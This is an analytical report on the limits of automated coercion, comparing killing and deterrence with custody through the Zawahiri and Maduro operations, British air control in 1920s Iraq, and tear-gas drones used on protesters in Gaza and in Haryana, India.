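# Destructive and Custodial Coercion and the Limits of Automated Enforcement

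## What custody requires that killing and deterring do not

State coercion is a government's use or threat of force to make people do what it wants or stop them from acting against it. Governments have always done this through soldiers, police officers and prison guards, and they now do part of it with machines. Machines suit some of this work much better than the rest. For example, a drone can kill a suspect in a house but cannot bring them to court.

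Two American operations show the difference. On the morning of 31 July 2022, Kabul time, a drone fired two Hellfire missiles at Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of a house in the city. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), the United States had no personnel in Kabul, and only Zawahiri was killed. The Americans had no further work to do at the house once he was dead.

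On 3 January 2026 the United States set out to capture Nicolás Maduro alive. Maduro, then president of Venezuela, faced narcoterrorism charges in New York. Deseret News (2026) reported that 150 aircraft took part in the operation and dismantled Venezuelan air defences so that helicopters could land troops where Maduro was. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose account appears in Defense One (2026), said an "apprehension force" entered the compound and sealed off the area while it seized him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said FBI agents arrested Maduro on the spot and read him his rights. The operation killed at least 80 people and injured about half a dozen American soldiers.

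Two days after Maduro's custody began, armed guards took him, his hands zip-tied, from a Brooklyn detention centre to a federal court. RTÉ reported that he wore ankle shackles and followed the hearing through an interpreter. He was shackled again in October when he pleaded not guilty to new charges (Fisher, 2026, *Nicolás Maduro indictment*). His trial is set for 1 June 2027 (Fisher, 2026, *Judge sets June 1, 2027 for trial of Nicolás Maduro, wife*). By then the United States will have held him for almost seventeen months, and every day someone has to feed him, guard him and take responsibility for his health.

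The comparison is lopsided because Maduro was a head of state protected by air defences. Two detectives might be enough to arrest an ordinary suspect in a flat, but they would still have to go there in person.

### The terms, and eight tasks

*Destructive coercion* is force, or the threat of it, that works by killing people, injuring them or driving them away. *Custodial coercion* is force that puts people or places under lasting control by stopping, searching, arresting, detaining and holding territory. *Dispersal* means driving a crowd from a place without taking anyone into custody. It is destructive coercion even when nobody dies, because it works by hurting or frightening people until they leave. An *enforcer* is a person who carries out coercion for a state, such as a police officer, soldier, prison guard or militia member.

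One operation can mix destructive and custodial coercion, as the Caracas raid did. Deterrence can use either, since a government can threaten people with a missile or a prison sentence. The table compares eight tasks. In it, "graded force" means force that an enforcer can raise or lower as the other person resists or gives in, and "duty of care" means responsibility for the safety of the people under the enforcer's control.

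| Task | Physical contact | Duration | Identification of the person | Graded force | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | None | Moments | Only if the killing is selective | None | To bystanders |
| Deterring | None | As long as the threat must last | Must tell the defiant from the obedient | The threat must allow for restraint | To leave the obedient unharmed |
| Dispersing | Little or none | Minutes to hours | None | Some | To leave a way out and help the injured |
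| Stopping | Little | Minutes | Often the purpose of the stop | Yes | Brief |
| Searching | Close | Minutes to hours | Usually | Yes | To the person and the property |
| Arresting | Close | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes, from second to second | Begins in full |
| Detaining | Repeated | Days to years | Yes, throughout | Yes | Food, medicine, protection from others |
| Holding ground | Regular | Months to years | Must tell residents from opponents | From a warning to combat | To everyone who lives there |

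Killing someone can require as much identification as arresting them. American analysts spent months establishing that the man on the balcony was Zawahiri. But that work ends with the missile strike, whereas a jailer has to know who is in the cell every day. A court can also free someone jailed by mistake, with whatever compensation the law allows, while there is no comparable remedy for someone killed by mistake.

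Graded force is probably the hardest requirement for a machine to meet. A person under arrest may walk along quietly, then pull away, then go limp, then stop breathing properly, and the officer has to respond differently each time. This is a large part of why robots struggle to arrest anyone. Holding ground also requires enough enforcers, usually expressed as a force ratio, the number of enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants.

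### Taking and making someone give

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction between taking what one wants by brute force and coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force has to overcome the opponent's strength, while coercion works on the opponent's wishes and fears and succeeds best when violence is threatened but not used.

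Schelling uses "coercion" more narrowly than this report does, to mean only force that works through the victim's choice. The same act can be brute force or coercion in his terms, depending on its purpose. He wrote that hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. This report calls both destructive coercion. Prison is likewise brute force in his terms if it is meant to keep criminals off the street, but coercion if it is meant to frighten would-be criminals, in which case success means few people behind bars rather than many.

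For a threat to work, the victim must know what the other side wants and expect pain for refusing. Schelling added that the victim must also believe that complying will avert the pain. A threat therefore includes a promise to spare the victim if he complies. Someone who expects to die either way may be terrified, but he has no reason to obey.

Schelling also observed that brute force can exclude, expel or exterminate, but that almost anything else requires the victim to do something, "even if only to stop or get out". Dispersal requires only that minimum, since people can leave in any direction, but arrest requires more. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but getting him to jail means using his own efforts. "Come-along" holds do this by causing pain that eases as long as he keeps walking.

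This argument does not strictly depend on the captor being human. An armed machine could order a man to walk to a cell, and many men would obey. But if a man sits down and refuses to move, two officers can pick him up and carry him, while a machine that can only shoot must kill him or let him stay where he is. If it kills him, it has failed to take him into custody.

### Knowing whom to punish

A threat that spares people who obey works only if someone can identify them. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas called this the identification problem and made it the centre of his theory. The problem arises because fighters, spies and helpers live among civilians and look like them. Kalyvas cited a CIA estimate that of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968, fewer than one in a hundred made contact with insurgents.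 An Indian officer said the government kept half a million men in Kashmir to deal with very few militants "because you don't know who they are."

Kalyvas separates selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or whom they are related to. Selective violence can still kill many people. By one estimate he cites, the Vietcong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years. But it requires information about individuals, and the best information comes from neighbours, who will talk only if they expect to survive doing so. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout, then returned home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped. An army that raids and leaves cannot protect such a man, so other villagers will learn not to inform.

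So control makes protection possible, protection brings in information, and information allows selective violence. Kalyvas therefore predicts that denunciations should be most common where one side dominates an area without wholly controlling it, and should stop where the two sides are evenly matched, because there the victim's family can easily denounce the informer to the other side. He also quotes a British officer who fought the Mau Mau rising in Kenya as saying, "You can't get much information out of a corpse." Prisoners can talk, so custody is another source of information.

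Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armies bomb and burn so readily because indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources than selective violence, though most armed groups eventually shift to the selective kind. The German occupiers of Greece made this shift only in part. After a wave of reprisals killed more than 1,300 villagers in December 1943, German commanders were ordered to seize the actual perpetrator first and to use reprisals only as a second resort. They never fully carried out the orders. The growth of the Security Battalions, a Greek auxiliary force whose members knew the local people, did make German violence more selective.

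In the Zawahiri strike, the United States killed one chosen man in a city it did not control. Technical and secret sources can therefore substitute for control when the target is a single person and several agencies can devote months to him. Kalyvas thought photographs and captured documents were hard to interpret and of limited use in contested areas, but he was writing before smartphones and cheap cameras were widespread, so his judgement may be out of date. Whether machines can now do for a whole population what those agencies did for one man is a separate and much harder question.

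### The deterrence condition

A little arithmetic brings Schelling's promise and Kalyvas's information together. Let *c* be what a person gives up by obeying, *H* the harm of being punished, *p* the chance of punishment for someone who defies the order and *q* the chance for someone who obeys it. Defying costs *p* × *H* on average. Obeying costs *c* plus *q* × *H*. The person does better by obeying when

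*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *H*

The threat of punishment gives people a reason to obey only to the extent that defiance makes punishment more likely. Suppose obeying does a person 10 units of harm and being punished does 100. A police force with good informants punishes 40 per cent of the defiant and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the obedient. Defiance then adds 38 units of expected harm from punishment (0.38 × 100), which is more than the 10 from obeying, so people obey. If an air force without informants punishes whole villages instead, the defiant still face a 40 per cent risk, but the obedient now face 35 per cent. Defiance then adds only 5 units, which is less than the 10 from obeying, so people no longer have a reason to obey.

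More bombing does not bring it back. If the risks rise to 80 and 75 per cent, the gap is still five points. Harsher punishment can work as long as some gap remains. With *H* at 300, the right-hand side is 15, and people obey again. But if the gap closes completely, no punishment is harsh enough.

It can even turn negative. Kalyvas describes how members of the Polish resistance under German occupation had better identity papers than other people, answers rehearsed for the police, and an organisation that could hide them. People outside the resistance took fewer precautions because they thought innocence would protect them. If a person's risk is 30 per cent after joining the rebels and 35 per cent if they stay obedient, every increase in *H* gives them more reason to join.

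One objection comes from the economics of courts, where the standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) set it out, holds that convicting an innocent person reduces deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. In the formula, raising *q* by a point has the same effect as lowering *p* by a point. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, replied that this holds for some mistakes about what a person did but fails when the court convicts the wrong person. Someone who robs a bank can still go to prison for a stranger's robbery. Robbers and non-robbers both face that risk, so it cancels out when *q* is subtracted from *p*.

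Lando's point is sound, and it narrows the claim about indiscriminate force. Random shelling could be added to the example of the police force with good informants, giving everyone, defiant or not, a 20 per cent chance of death. If the police punishment is also death, a person can suffer it only once, so the gap shrinks by a fifth, from 38 points to about 30. With these numbers, obeying is still the better choice, and would remain so until the shelling killed roughly 74 per cent of the population. Random violence on top of selective punishment therefore weakens the reason to obey rather slowly. That reason collapses when random violence *replaces* selective punishment, as it does when a government has aircraft over a district but no one on the ground.

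The formula also leaves out anger, which Kalyvas documents at length, and assumes that defiance is a real option, which it often isn't. Kalyvas calls his claim that indiscriminate violence backfires in civil war a conjecture, notes that controlled comparisons are lacking, and limits the claim to places where a rival can offer protection. In Argentina, armed leftist groups tried to provoke the army into indiscriminate violence, expecting a revolution to follow. The army responded with that violence, destroyed the groups, and left the population with nobody else to turn to. Where there is no rival, terror can make people passive, which is enough for some rulers. It produces much less of the active cooperation, such as informing or turning up for work, that Schelling thought force alone could never extract.

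### Off the scene and out of the decision

Discussions of military machines often conflate remote operation and autonomy, which have different consequences. In *remote operation*, a human controls the machine from a distance, so nobody on the operator's side is at risk on the scene, but a human still decides what the machine does. With *autonomy*, the machine selects and carries out an action without a human controlling that action.

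The Kabul strike was carried out remotely, but many people were involved in the decision. A team of independent analysts reviewed the evidence on who lived in the house, and government lawyers confirmed the legal basis. President Biden heard the proposal on 1 July, asked about the building's structure and the layout of its rooms, polled his advisers on 25 July and then authorised the strike. Any of these people could have objected. Conversely, an automatic gun at a border post can choose its own targets while soldiers sit a few metres behind it.

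Taking people off the scene limits what both sides can do. Schelling, writing about drivers contesting a junction, remarked that the threat of damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", because there is nobody inside to be afraid. An opponent can shoot down a drone but cannot frighten its crew into turning back. The government's absent operator, in turn, cannot talk with the people below, search a room or take anyone by the arm.

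Taking people out of the decision also removes anyone who might refuse. *Warfare* (2026) describes automated weapons systems as increasingly capable of replacing human soldiers. That claim concerns the battlefield, where much of the work is destructive. It is only weak evidence that machines could do the tasks in the lower half of the table, because a machine that can choose a target well may still be unable to handcuff a person.

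### Why refusal limits rulers

No ruler can coerce a country alone. He depends on enforcers, who can refuse to use force by declining orders, evading them or deserting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how step-by-step automation could weaken people's hold over their own institutions, describes two ways this restrains a government. If a government antagonises its police, intelligence services and army too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Short of that, whole organisations or individual members can refuse particular orders. The paper argues that automating the security forces would weaken both restraints.

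Much of this restraint goes unrecorded, because a ruler who doubts that the army would fire on a crowd may never give an order for it to refuse. The restraint is also unreliable. Many troops have fired when told to, and the German units in Greece had no family in the villages they burned. A government can exploit the absence of such ties by sending enforcers from one region or ethnic group to police another.

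That remedy runs into Kalyvas's problem, though, because outsiders may be more willing to shoot but don't know whom to target. Only local enforcers can tell rebels from their relatives, and they have the most reason to hesitate because they may be related to the same people.

Custodial work also gives enforcers more chances to refuse quietly. A commander can count the bombs a pilot brings home, but a policeman who falsely reports that a wanted man was out, or a guard who waves a car through a checkpoint, leaves little evidence for a superior to find. A government that wants to hold people and places has to trust thousands of these enforcers on every shift.

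## British air control in Iraq in the 1920s

In the 1920s Britain tried to keep order across Iraq with bombers in place of most of its soldiers. British and Indian troops had taken the country from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War, and Britain then ran it under a League of Nations mandate. The Royal Air Force (RAF) called its method *air control*. When a tribe defied the government, the RAF threatened to bomb it, and if the threat failed, the RAF bombed it until its leaders gave in.

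The scheme grew out of an expensive revolt. In 1920 Kurds and Arabs, to whom Britain had promised self-government, rose against an administration staffed from India. According to the military historian James Corum's *The Myth of Air Control* (2000), Britain had 60,200 men in Iraq when the fighting began. Britain needed another 19 battalions, about 29,400 men, and did not win until the end of the year. The campaign left 1,040 soldiers dead or missing and an estimated 8,450 rebels dead, and it cost £40 million.

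The RAF offered a cheaper alternative, which would also help it justify its independence. It had been a separate service only since April 1918, and the army and navy both wanted to absorb it again. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, needed a role for it that would justify keeping it separate. In early 1920, eight aircraft helped defeat a long-standing rebel leader in British Somaliland within weeks, at a cost of £80,000. Most of their missions, however, supported ground troops. At the Cairo Conference of March 1921, which Winston Churchill chaired as Colonial Secretary, Trenchard proposed that the RAF take over in Iraq. Sir John Salmond took command there on 1 October 1922, becoming the first airman to direct all military operations in a country.

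The table shows the change. The squadron and troop numbers come from Corum, and the spending figures come from MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), Vinay Lal's review of David Omissi's standard history.

| | Before RAF command | Under RAF command |
|---|---|---|
| RAF squadrons | 2 in 1920, rising to 4 during the revolt | 8 |
| RAF armoured-car companies | None | 4 |
| British and Indian troops | 60,200, plus about 29,400 reinforcements | 6 Indian battalions in summer 1923; at least a brigade until the 1930s |
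| British military spending | Over £20 million | Under £3.5 million in 1925 |

The share of this saving due to aircraft depends on the starting year, which Lal does not give for the higher figure. Britain was cutting its forces everywhere, and according to Newton, in *The RAF's Special Force Before the Special Duties Squadrons*, its total defence spending fell by 75 per cent between 1919 and 1921, before the RAF took over in Iraq. India and Iraq also paid part of the cost. Britain announced that it had withdrawn its army but said little about the Indian brigades that replaced it, which the government of India funded. Iraqi revenue paid for a new Iraqi army.

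### From demand to submission

For decades the British had answered raids and refusals to obey with punitive expeditions. A column of troops marched to a tribe's main village, burned houses and crops, killed anyone who resisted and went home. Under air control, aircraft replaced the column. Officials first made a demand. If the tribe ignored it, aircraft dropped leaflets or an officer went in person to warn that bombing would follow, which was supposed to give people time to leave. The RAF then attacked houses and livestock until the leaders came in and accepted the terms.

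Early plans relied much more on killing than later ones did. Wing Commander J. A. Chamier wrote in 1921 that the RAF should choose "the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe" and attack its people, crops and cattle day and night, so that afterwards a threat would be enough. A draft RAF manual for Iraq stated that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a full-sized village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants. When Labour took office in 1924, the new Colonial Secretary, James Thomas, complained that he could not easily defend heavy casualties in Parliament. Later drafts of the manual emphasized warnings and the disruption of daily life.

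Newton retells an account by John Glubb, an army officer working for the RAF, who had orders to tell a group of settlements between Baghdad and Basra to pay their taxes or be bombed. The British official in charge of the area stayed in the main town because he thought the countryside too dangerous, and the sheikhs avoided the town because they feared prison. Glubb went out to the paramount sheikh, who took him in as a guest, and they talked for two days. He learned that farmers upstream had diverted the irrigation water, so the crops had died and the villagers had nothing to pay with. Glubb also admitted that he had come to map the villages and draw up a list of targets.

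The sheikhs still refused to report to the official. The next day Glubb led a flight of aircraft over the villages. Once the people had scattered and hidden, the RAF bombed the sheikhs' houses and dispersed the flocks. The sheikhs then came into town, where Glubb had arranged for the Iraqi interior minister to meet them. They agreed on a way to regulate the water, and the tribes could pay.

The bombing brought the sheikhs to the meeting, but it could not make the villagers pay money they did not have. Glubb found out what was wrong by talking to them. He also told the RAF which homes belonged to the men who had refused, so it bombed those homes rather than the whole village, as the deterrence condition requires.

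The RAF bombed several other tribes for not paying tax. The Colonial Office thought this heavy-handed, but the high commissioner in Baghdad regarded non-payment as defiance of British rule, and the bombing continued with little publicity. Corum judges that tax compliance eventually became satisfactory. Since taxes funded the Iraqi army, bombing helped pay for ground troops. The RAF also bombed tribes that raided caravans. In 1925 an officer in southern Iraq used demonstration flights and warned that the next ones would be attacks, which made tribes move away from a border where Saudi raiders were likely to strike. In Aden in 1933, a threat alone made Yemeni raiders return stolen livestock, hostages and ransom money.

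Britain also used aircraft to make men surrender. Two accounts of what appears to be the same operation, at Samawah on the Euphrates, disagree about whether the aircraft dropped bombs. In Newton's version, the government summoned 42 sheikhs and one came. Aircraft then dropped leaflets, and the rest surrendered within a day without being bombed. A cable from Baghdad in Press' *Persuasive Air Bombing* (1924) reported that three of forty sheikhs came, that aircraft then bombed continuously for 24 hours, and that all the sheikhs surrendered. The newspaper's version is probably right, because Newton's source is an article by Salmond, the commander whose method was in question, and because the historian Peter Sluglett, in an account on Global Policy Forum, calls the action around Samawah that winter the RAF's largest offensive in southern Iraq in the 1920s.

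In both versions the sheikhs had to come in on their own, because a bomber could not fetch them. The newspaper also mentioned troops guarding the airfields, and mounted police who rode out to other districts to receive the sheikhs' promises of obedience.

### The people on the ground

The RAF knew that it could not learn enough from the air. One of its officers, Ralph Cochrane, wrote in 1931 that the essence of air control was "an accurate and detailed knowledge of the people", which meant constant contact with them. The RAF therefore posted Special Service Officers, including Glubb, to live among the tribes, often alone. They collected intelligence, delivered demands, picked out targets and mediated disputes.

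Few airmen wanted the work, even though the RAF offered extra marks in the staff college examination and an allowance for a horse, a groom and an interpreter. The RAF still had to recruit from the army, because it could teach a soldier about aircraft faster than it could teach a pilot Arabic and tribal politics. H. P. W. Hutson, an army officer already in Iraq, took the post at Fallujah for an extra £20 a month and was the only Englishman in the city.

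These officers could become attached to the people they watched. Newton found many telegrams in which they interceded for the tribes, and some officers stayed for more than ten years. In 1927 Trenchard complained of British officers in Iraq who were "not thoroughly loyal" to the opinions of their head offices. Air control needed fewer soldiers, but it still depended on the judgement of a few men whom London could hardly supervise.

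A good deal of ordinary force backed them. Armoured cars took Special Service Officers to forward posts. The Levies, local troops under British officers, and the police together numbered about 15,000 men, and the British made 5,000 of them the core of an Iraqi army. By 1926 that army had six infantry battalions, four cavalry regiments and four artillery batteries. Newton writes that the British Army cut its garrison to four battalions, half of them Indian, as soon as Salmond took over, and later left Iraq altogether. Corum's figures for Indian troops in the table suggest that this withdrawal was incomplete.

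RAF officers at first admitted that they needed the army. One wrote in 1922 that he was not suggesting "that aircraft alone can garrison any country". By the 1930s, with its independence secure, the RAF had begun to play down the army's role in its accounts, and a history published in 1945 left the army out of the colonial campaigns entirely. Later writers built on that version. The political scientist Robert Pape cites the Turkish withdrawal from Iraq's northern border in 1924 as a success for the threat of bombing, but Corum points out that the army had six battalions north of Mosul at the time.

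### Sheikh Mahmud and the wrong villages

Bombing failed most plainly against the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud. The British had exiled him after the 1920 revolt and let him return in 1923 on condition that he support them. When he began secretly negotiating with the Turks, fighting broke out, and the RAF bombed his capital, Sulaimaniya, for several months. The bombing had no noticeable effect on his supporters' morale. His men camouflaged their camps and moved at night. An army officer who took part wrote that the RAF consistently exaggerated the casualties it inflicted.

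British, Iraqi and police columns chased Mahmud for three years, with aircraft mainly scouting for them, before he went into exile in Iran. They had not taken him into custody, and he came back in October 1930. This time the British prohibited the bombing of villages because they thought it would probably win him support. Iraqi columns had to find his fighters and pin them down before the RAF attacked.

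Villagers in Kurdistan and Aden and on India's North-West Frontier also adapted to bombing by digging shelters, and the Kurds posted lookouts who sent up smoke when aircraft approached. Corum describes a cycle in which a tribe stole cattle or raided a police post, was bombed, stopped, and did the same again a year or so later.

The bombing was also inaccurate. Many of the Bristol Fighters used for this work had no bombsights. Of 182 bombs that the RAF dropped on the North-West Frontier in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages completely. Crews also bombed the villages of friendly tribes by mistake, because one valley looked much like another from 7,000 feet. Nobody knows how often this happened, since the victims had no way to complain to Parliament and the RAF was unlikely to publicise its errors.

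Better aim would have solved only part of the problem. A flight commander on the North-West Frontier in the 1930s recalled warning troublesome tribes that he would bomb any assembly, which usually meant ten people. He could count the people below him but had no means of telling what they had done. He once counted nine, decided that was within ten per cent and, in his words, "blew them up".

### Cheap, humane and effective?

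The RAF's defenders claimed that air control saved lives as well as money. Basil Liddell Hart, an influential military writer, argued that prompt bombing stopped trouble before it grew, with "an immense saving of blood and treasure". Their case has some merit when air control is compared with earlier methods, since army expeditions had also burned food stores and shelled villages, and villagers who were warned could at least leave before the bombs fell.

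Warnings were unreliable. The Air Ministry maintained that crews always gave them, but on the North-West Frontier in the 1920s crews often bombed without warning. The claim that air control caused few casualties can't be checked. Corum found that the RAF learned to report deaths in vague terms, and the historian Priya Satia, who criticizes the scheme at length in *The Defense of Inhumanity*, writes that no one counted the dead. In 1921 the Air Staff suggested, in a passage Lal quotes, that it might be better "to preserve appearances" by nominally confining bombing to military targets, because air warfare had made such limits impossible to keep.

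Historians disagree about whether air control worked. Omissi concluded that by 1925 it had "successfully maintained British influence in Iraq" without the expense of an army garrison. Satia, in *Drones* (2014), calls the experiment a failure. They are partly judging different things. Britain kept its influence cheaply, but it faced four major rebellions during the mandate, which Corum puts at 14 years, and it never settled the Kurdish demand for self-government that lay behind much of the fighting.

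Satia also argues that air power appealed to the British because surveillance from above seemed to offer a way to know a region they considered otherwise unknowable. Newton disputes this picture of ignorance. He calls it a myth that airmen prepared for Iraq by reading the *Arabian Nights*, and points to detailed official handbooks on its tribes, towns and mules. Still, Glubb had to visit the sheikhs to learn about their water. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Newton's later book reports a similar conclusion, that the system mostly worked in Iraq, chiefly because of the Special Service Officers, and that bombing alone was more likely to provoke resistance.

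### From the countryside to the city

Britain wanted little from rural Iraq beyond enough calm to run air routes to India and cut the cost of policing. A tribe met most of Britain's demands if it paid its taxes, stopped raiding and sent its sheikh when summoned, and the sheikh could agree to all of this on everyone's behalf. Britain could then leave the village alone for months.

A regime can rarely control its own cities by bombing them. It wants people at work every day, and it has to find the organiser of a strike among thousands of neighbours who may not be involved. An apartment block has no equivalent of a tribal sheikh who can answer for its residents. Bombing it would destroy part of the regime's own tax base and might kill the families of its police. Air control is therefore a poor model for ruling a capital, though a fair one for a government that wants only to keep a remote province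 from open defiance.

The British army reached a similar view in Palestine, where an Arab revolt broke out in 1936 and much of the fighting took place in towns. Arthur Harris, the RAF commander there, proposed dropping a 250- or 500-pound bomb on "each village that speaks out of turn". The army refused and sent in thousands of troops. Corum thinks the army was right, because Palestine was more urban than Iraq and better connected to the outside world, and the RAF would soon have destroyed the wrong village in full view of the press. Small drones, such as those Haiti has used against gangs in its capital, weaken the objection about accuracy, but they still cannot search a house.

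British officials raised the possibility of using air control against striking workers at home and against the Irish. According to Lal, Britain never used it in the British Isles.

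## Tear-gas drones against crowds in Gaza and India

A tear-gas drone is a small remote-controlled aircraft that carries gas canisters over a crowd and drops them. Israel's Border Police flew one over the Gaza Strip in March 2018, in one of the first recorded uses. In February 2024 police in the north Indian state of Haryana used similar drones against farmers marching to Delhi. The farmers stopped and camped on the highway for thirteen months, until thousands of police officers on foot, from the neighbouring state of Punjab, removed them.

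### Gaza from 2018

On a Friday at the end of March 2018, tens of thousands of Gazans protested for the right to return to land, now in Israel, that their families had fled in the 1948 war. Some threw stones and petrol bombs at the border fence and the troops behind it. A reporter for the news agency AFP, whose account appears in Ynet's *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*, watched a drone release about ten gas canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres. The falling canisters injured a number of people. Without air resistance, an object dropped from that height would land at 50 to 70 kilometres an hour.

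Micky Rosenfeld, a police spokesman, said the Border Police had also used the drone near Gaza a few weeks earlier. He said it released gas "in areas that we want to prevent protesters from reaching". Gas can hold ground this way only briefly, because the wind thins the cloud, people walk back, and the drone has to return with more. Between flights at Gaza, a fence and armed soldiers guarded the border.

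Those soldiers went on shooting. *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* reports that 189 Palestinians died at the protest sites by the end of 2018, and that Israeli forces killed 183 of them with live ammunition. Live fire wounded another 6,106. Bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets and gas canisters injured 3,098 more, but that figure doesn't show how many of the canisters came from drones. The soldiers might have shot even more people without the gas, but having a less lethal weapon did not stop them from using live ammunition.

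Israeli forces already threw tear gas by hand and fired it from vehicles, so drones mainly extended its range. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by the human rights groups INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, reports that a foreign correspondent saw a drone drop gas about 500 metres beyond the fence, over a communal tent of women and children who were not protesting. The UN commission also found that a drone had dropped tear gas on a field hospital with clear medical markings.

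The people in the tent were already staying away from the fence, as the soldiers wanted. By the deterrence condition, gassing them anyway gave them less reason to stay away. The drone carries a camera, and its operator can release the canisters one at a time or all together, so its equipment does not explain the mistake, if it was one. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights nevertheless call the weapon inherently inaccurate and doubt that police can use it proportionately.

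Britain never used air control at home, but Israel's police began using gas drones against Israeli citizens in 2022. That January, thousands gathered in the Negev desert to protest against the dispossession of Palestinian Bedouin, who are Israeli citizens. Police dispersed them with sponge bullets, stun grenades and gas from drones. In April and May, police dropped gas on worshippers at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem in response to riots there. Photographs show women, children and old people running in every direction as the capsules fell.

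### Shambhu, February 2024

The Indian farmers came from more than 200 unions and wanted, among other things, a legal guarantee of minimum prices for their crops, which the government had promised in 2021. Those from Punjab had to cross Haryana to reach Delhi. Haryana's authorities decided to stop them at the state border, and drones were a small part of their preparations. Amnesty International's *India* (2024) describes how they blocked the way with concrete, iron nails and barbed wire. They also banned gatherings of more than four people in 15 of the state's districts and cut off the internet in at least seven. DW's *India* adds that police set up temporary jails and reportedly tested the gas drones beforehand at Shambhu, a village on the border.

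At Shambhu, paramilitary troops formed the first line and Haryana's police the second. Thousands of farmers arrived on 13 February 2024 and used tractors to pull away some of the concrete and nails. The security forces responded with water cannon and tear gas, and farmers threw stones. *'Delhi Chalo': Farmers try to break through road blocks* (2024), a news agency report in Udayavani, reports that a drone dropped some of the gas shells. Farm leaders alleged that police also fired rubber bullets.

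Police sources told the press that police had used at least 4,500 gas grenades in six hours, more than twelve a minute, from both guns and drones. If each drone carried ten canisters, as the one in Gaza did, dropping them all from drones would have taken 450 flights, so guns probably fired most of them.

Accounts differ on whose drones they were. Deccan Herald's *What are Drone Tear Smoke Launchers used by Haryana* attributes them to a unit of the Border Security Force, a federal paramilitary force that introduced a gas-dropping launcher in 2022. It gives the launcher's range as up to 400 or 500 metres. But in Scroll's *Farmers protest isn't the only target of drones deployed by Indian security*, a Haryana police official said the drones came from DRIISHYA, a drone company backed by the state government. If he was right, that range may not apply to them. Another official said the police chose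 drones because they could deliver gas farther away than the usual guns.

Farm leaders alleged that gas fell on elderly farmers waiting by their trailers, well behind the barricades. If so, Haryana's police repeated what Israel's police had done in Gaza, and the drones' longer reach again made it possible.

Many farmers did not realize at first that they were under attack from the air. Tejvir Singh, who was there, told Scroll that the crowd was too loud for anyone to hear the drones. When the farmers spotted them, they assumed the drones were filming, as Indian police drones had done at earlier protests. Then someone noticed the shells were falling from above rather than coming from the front.

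After several hours, the farmers called off the march for the day. They gathered again the next morning, and security forces fired more gas at around eight o'clock. This time the farmers flew hundreds of kites, hoping to tangle the drones in the strings. One farmer told The Tribune that it had worked, but it did not ground the drones for long. A photograph in *India Clamps Down on Dissent with Drones* (Chandran, 2024) shows a man at Shambhu on 21 February aiming a slingshot at a drone that was firing gas shells.

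Turning the farmers back did not end their attempts to march, and Haryana used gas and water cannon to stop a later march from the border. The Mooknayak's *'Delhi Chalo' Temporarily Suspended* reported that, according to farmers, at least eight people were hurt.

It is impossible to measure how much the drones contributed. Gas drove people back from the barricades for a while, but the barricades would have slowed the tractors without it, and the troops behind them would have had to deal with anyone who climbed over. Haryana did not trust drones alone to keep the protesters back.

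### Emptying the camps

The farmers settled on the highway at Shambhu and at Khanauri, another crossing between the two states, and stayed for 400 days. Punjab's police came to remove them on the evening of 19 March 2025.

The police had already detained the farm leaders Sarwan Singh Pandher and Jagjit Singh Dallewal, stopping them on the road as they returned from talks with federal ministers in Chandigarh. The police commander, Mandeep Singh Sidhu, then told the farmers at the Khanauri camp, "We are over 3,000, and you are only a few hundred," according to Maktoob Media's *Shambhu, Khanauri protest sites cleared, farm leaders detained by Punjab Police* (2025). He said that their leaders were in detention, that the police would clear the site whatever happened, and that he would prefer everyone to board the buses voluntarily.

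The Tribune (2025) reported more than 5,000 police across both camps. This is compatible with Sidhu's figure, which covered Khanauri alone, and together the two figures suggest roughly 2,000 officers at Shambhu. But Sidhu had a reason to round up, because he was trying to persuade people that resistance was hopeless.

Officers at Khanauri went from tent to tent and detained anyone they found inside, more than 200 people by the time of The Tribune's report. The authorities had cut off the electricity, so the police worked by torchlight. They took many of the detained leaders and women to a police training centre in an old fort, which they had turned into a makeshift detention centre. Dallewal, who had been on hunger strike since November, left in an ambulance. Other officers moved the farmers' vehicles. *India detains protesting farmers, camps bulldozed* (Fatimah, 2025) describes video of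 police bulldozing tents and stages.

A senior officer, Nanak Singh, said the police had not needed force because nobody resisted, and that some farmers who were willing to go home had left by bus. But The Tribune had reported earlier that evening that the farmers at Shambhu were chanting slogans and refusing to leave, and Maktoob Media mentions a clash when police detained the leaders. Neither outlet describes a battle at the camps.

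A drone with a loudspeaker could have delivered Sidhu's speech word for word, but the farmers had reason to believe Sidhu because the 3,000 people behind him could pick up anyone who sat down and carry them to a bus. These people could also tell a man who wanted to go home from one who had to be detained, and see that a hunger striker needed an ambulance.

The two operations differed in too many ways to count as a trial in which drones failed and police succeeded.

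| | February 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Haryana's police, with paramilitary troops | Punjab's police |
| Aim | Stop the march at the state line | Remove the camps and reopen the highway |
| Crowd | Thousands, with tractors | A few hundred at Khanauri |
| Leaders | At liberty | In detention |
| Main means | Barricades, gas from guns and drones, water cannon | Officers on foot, buses, bulldozers |
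| Result | The march halted and the farmers camped | Both camps empty the same night |

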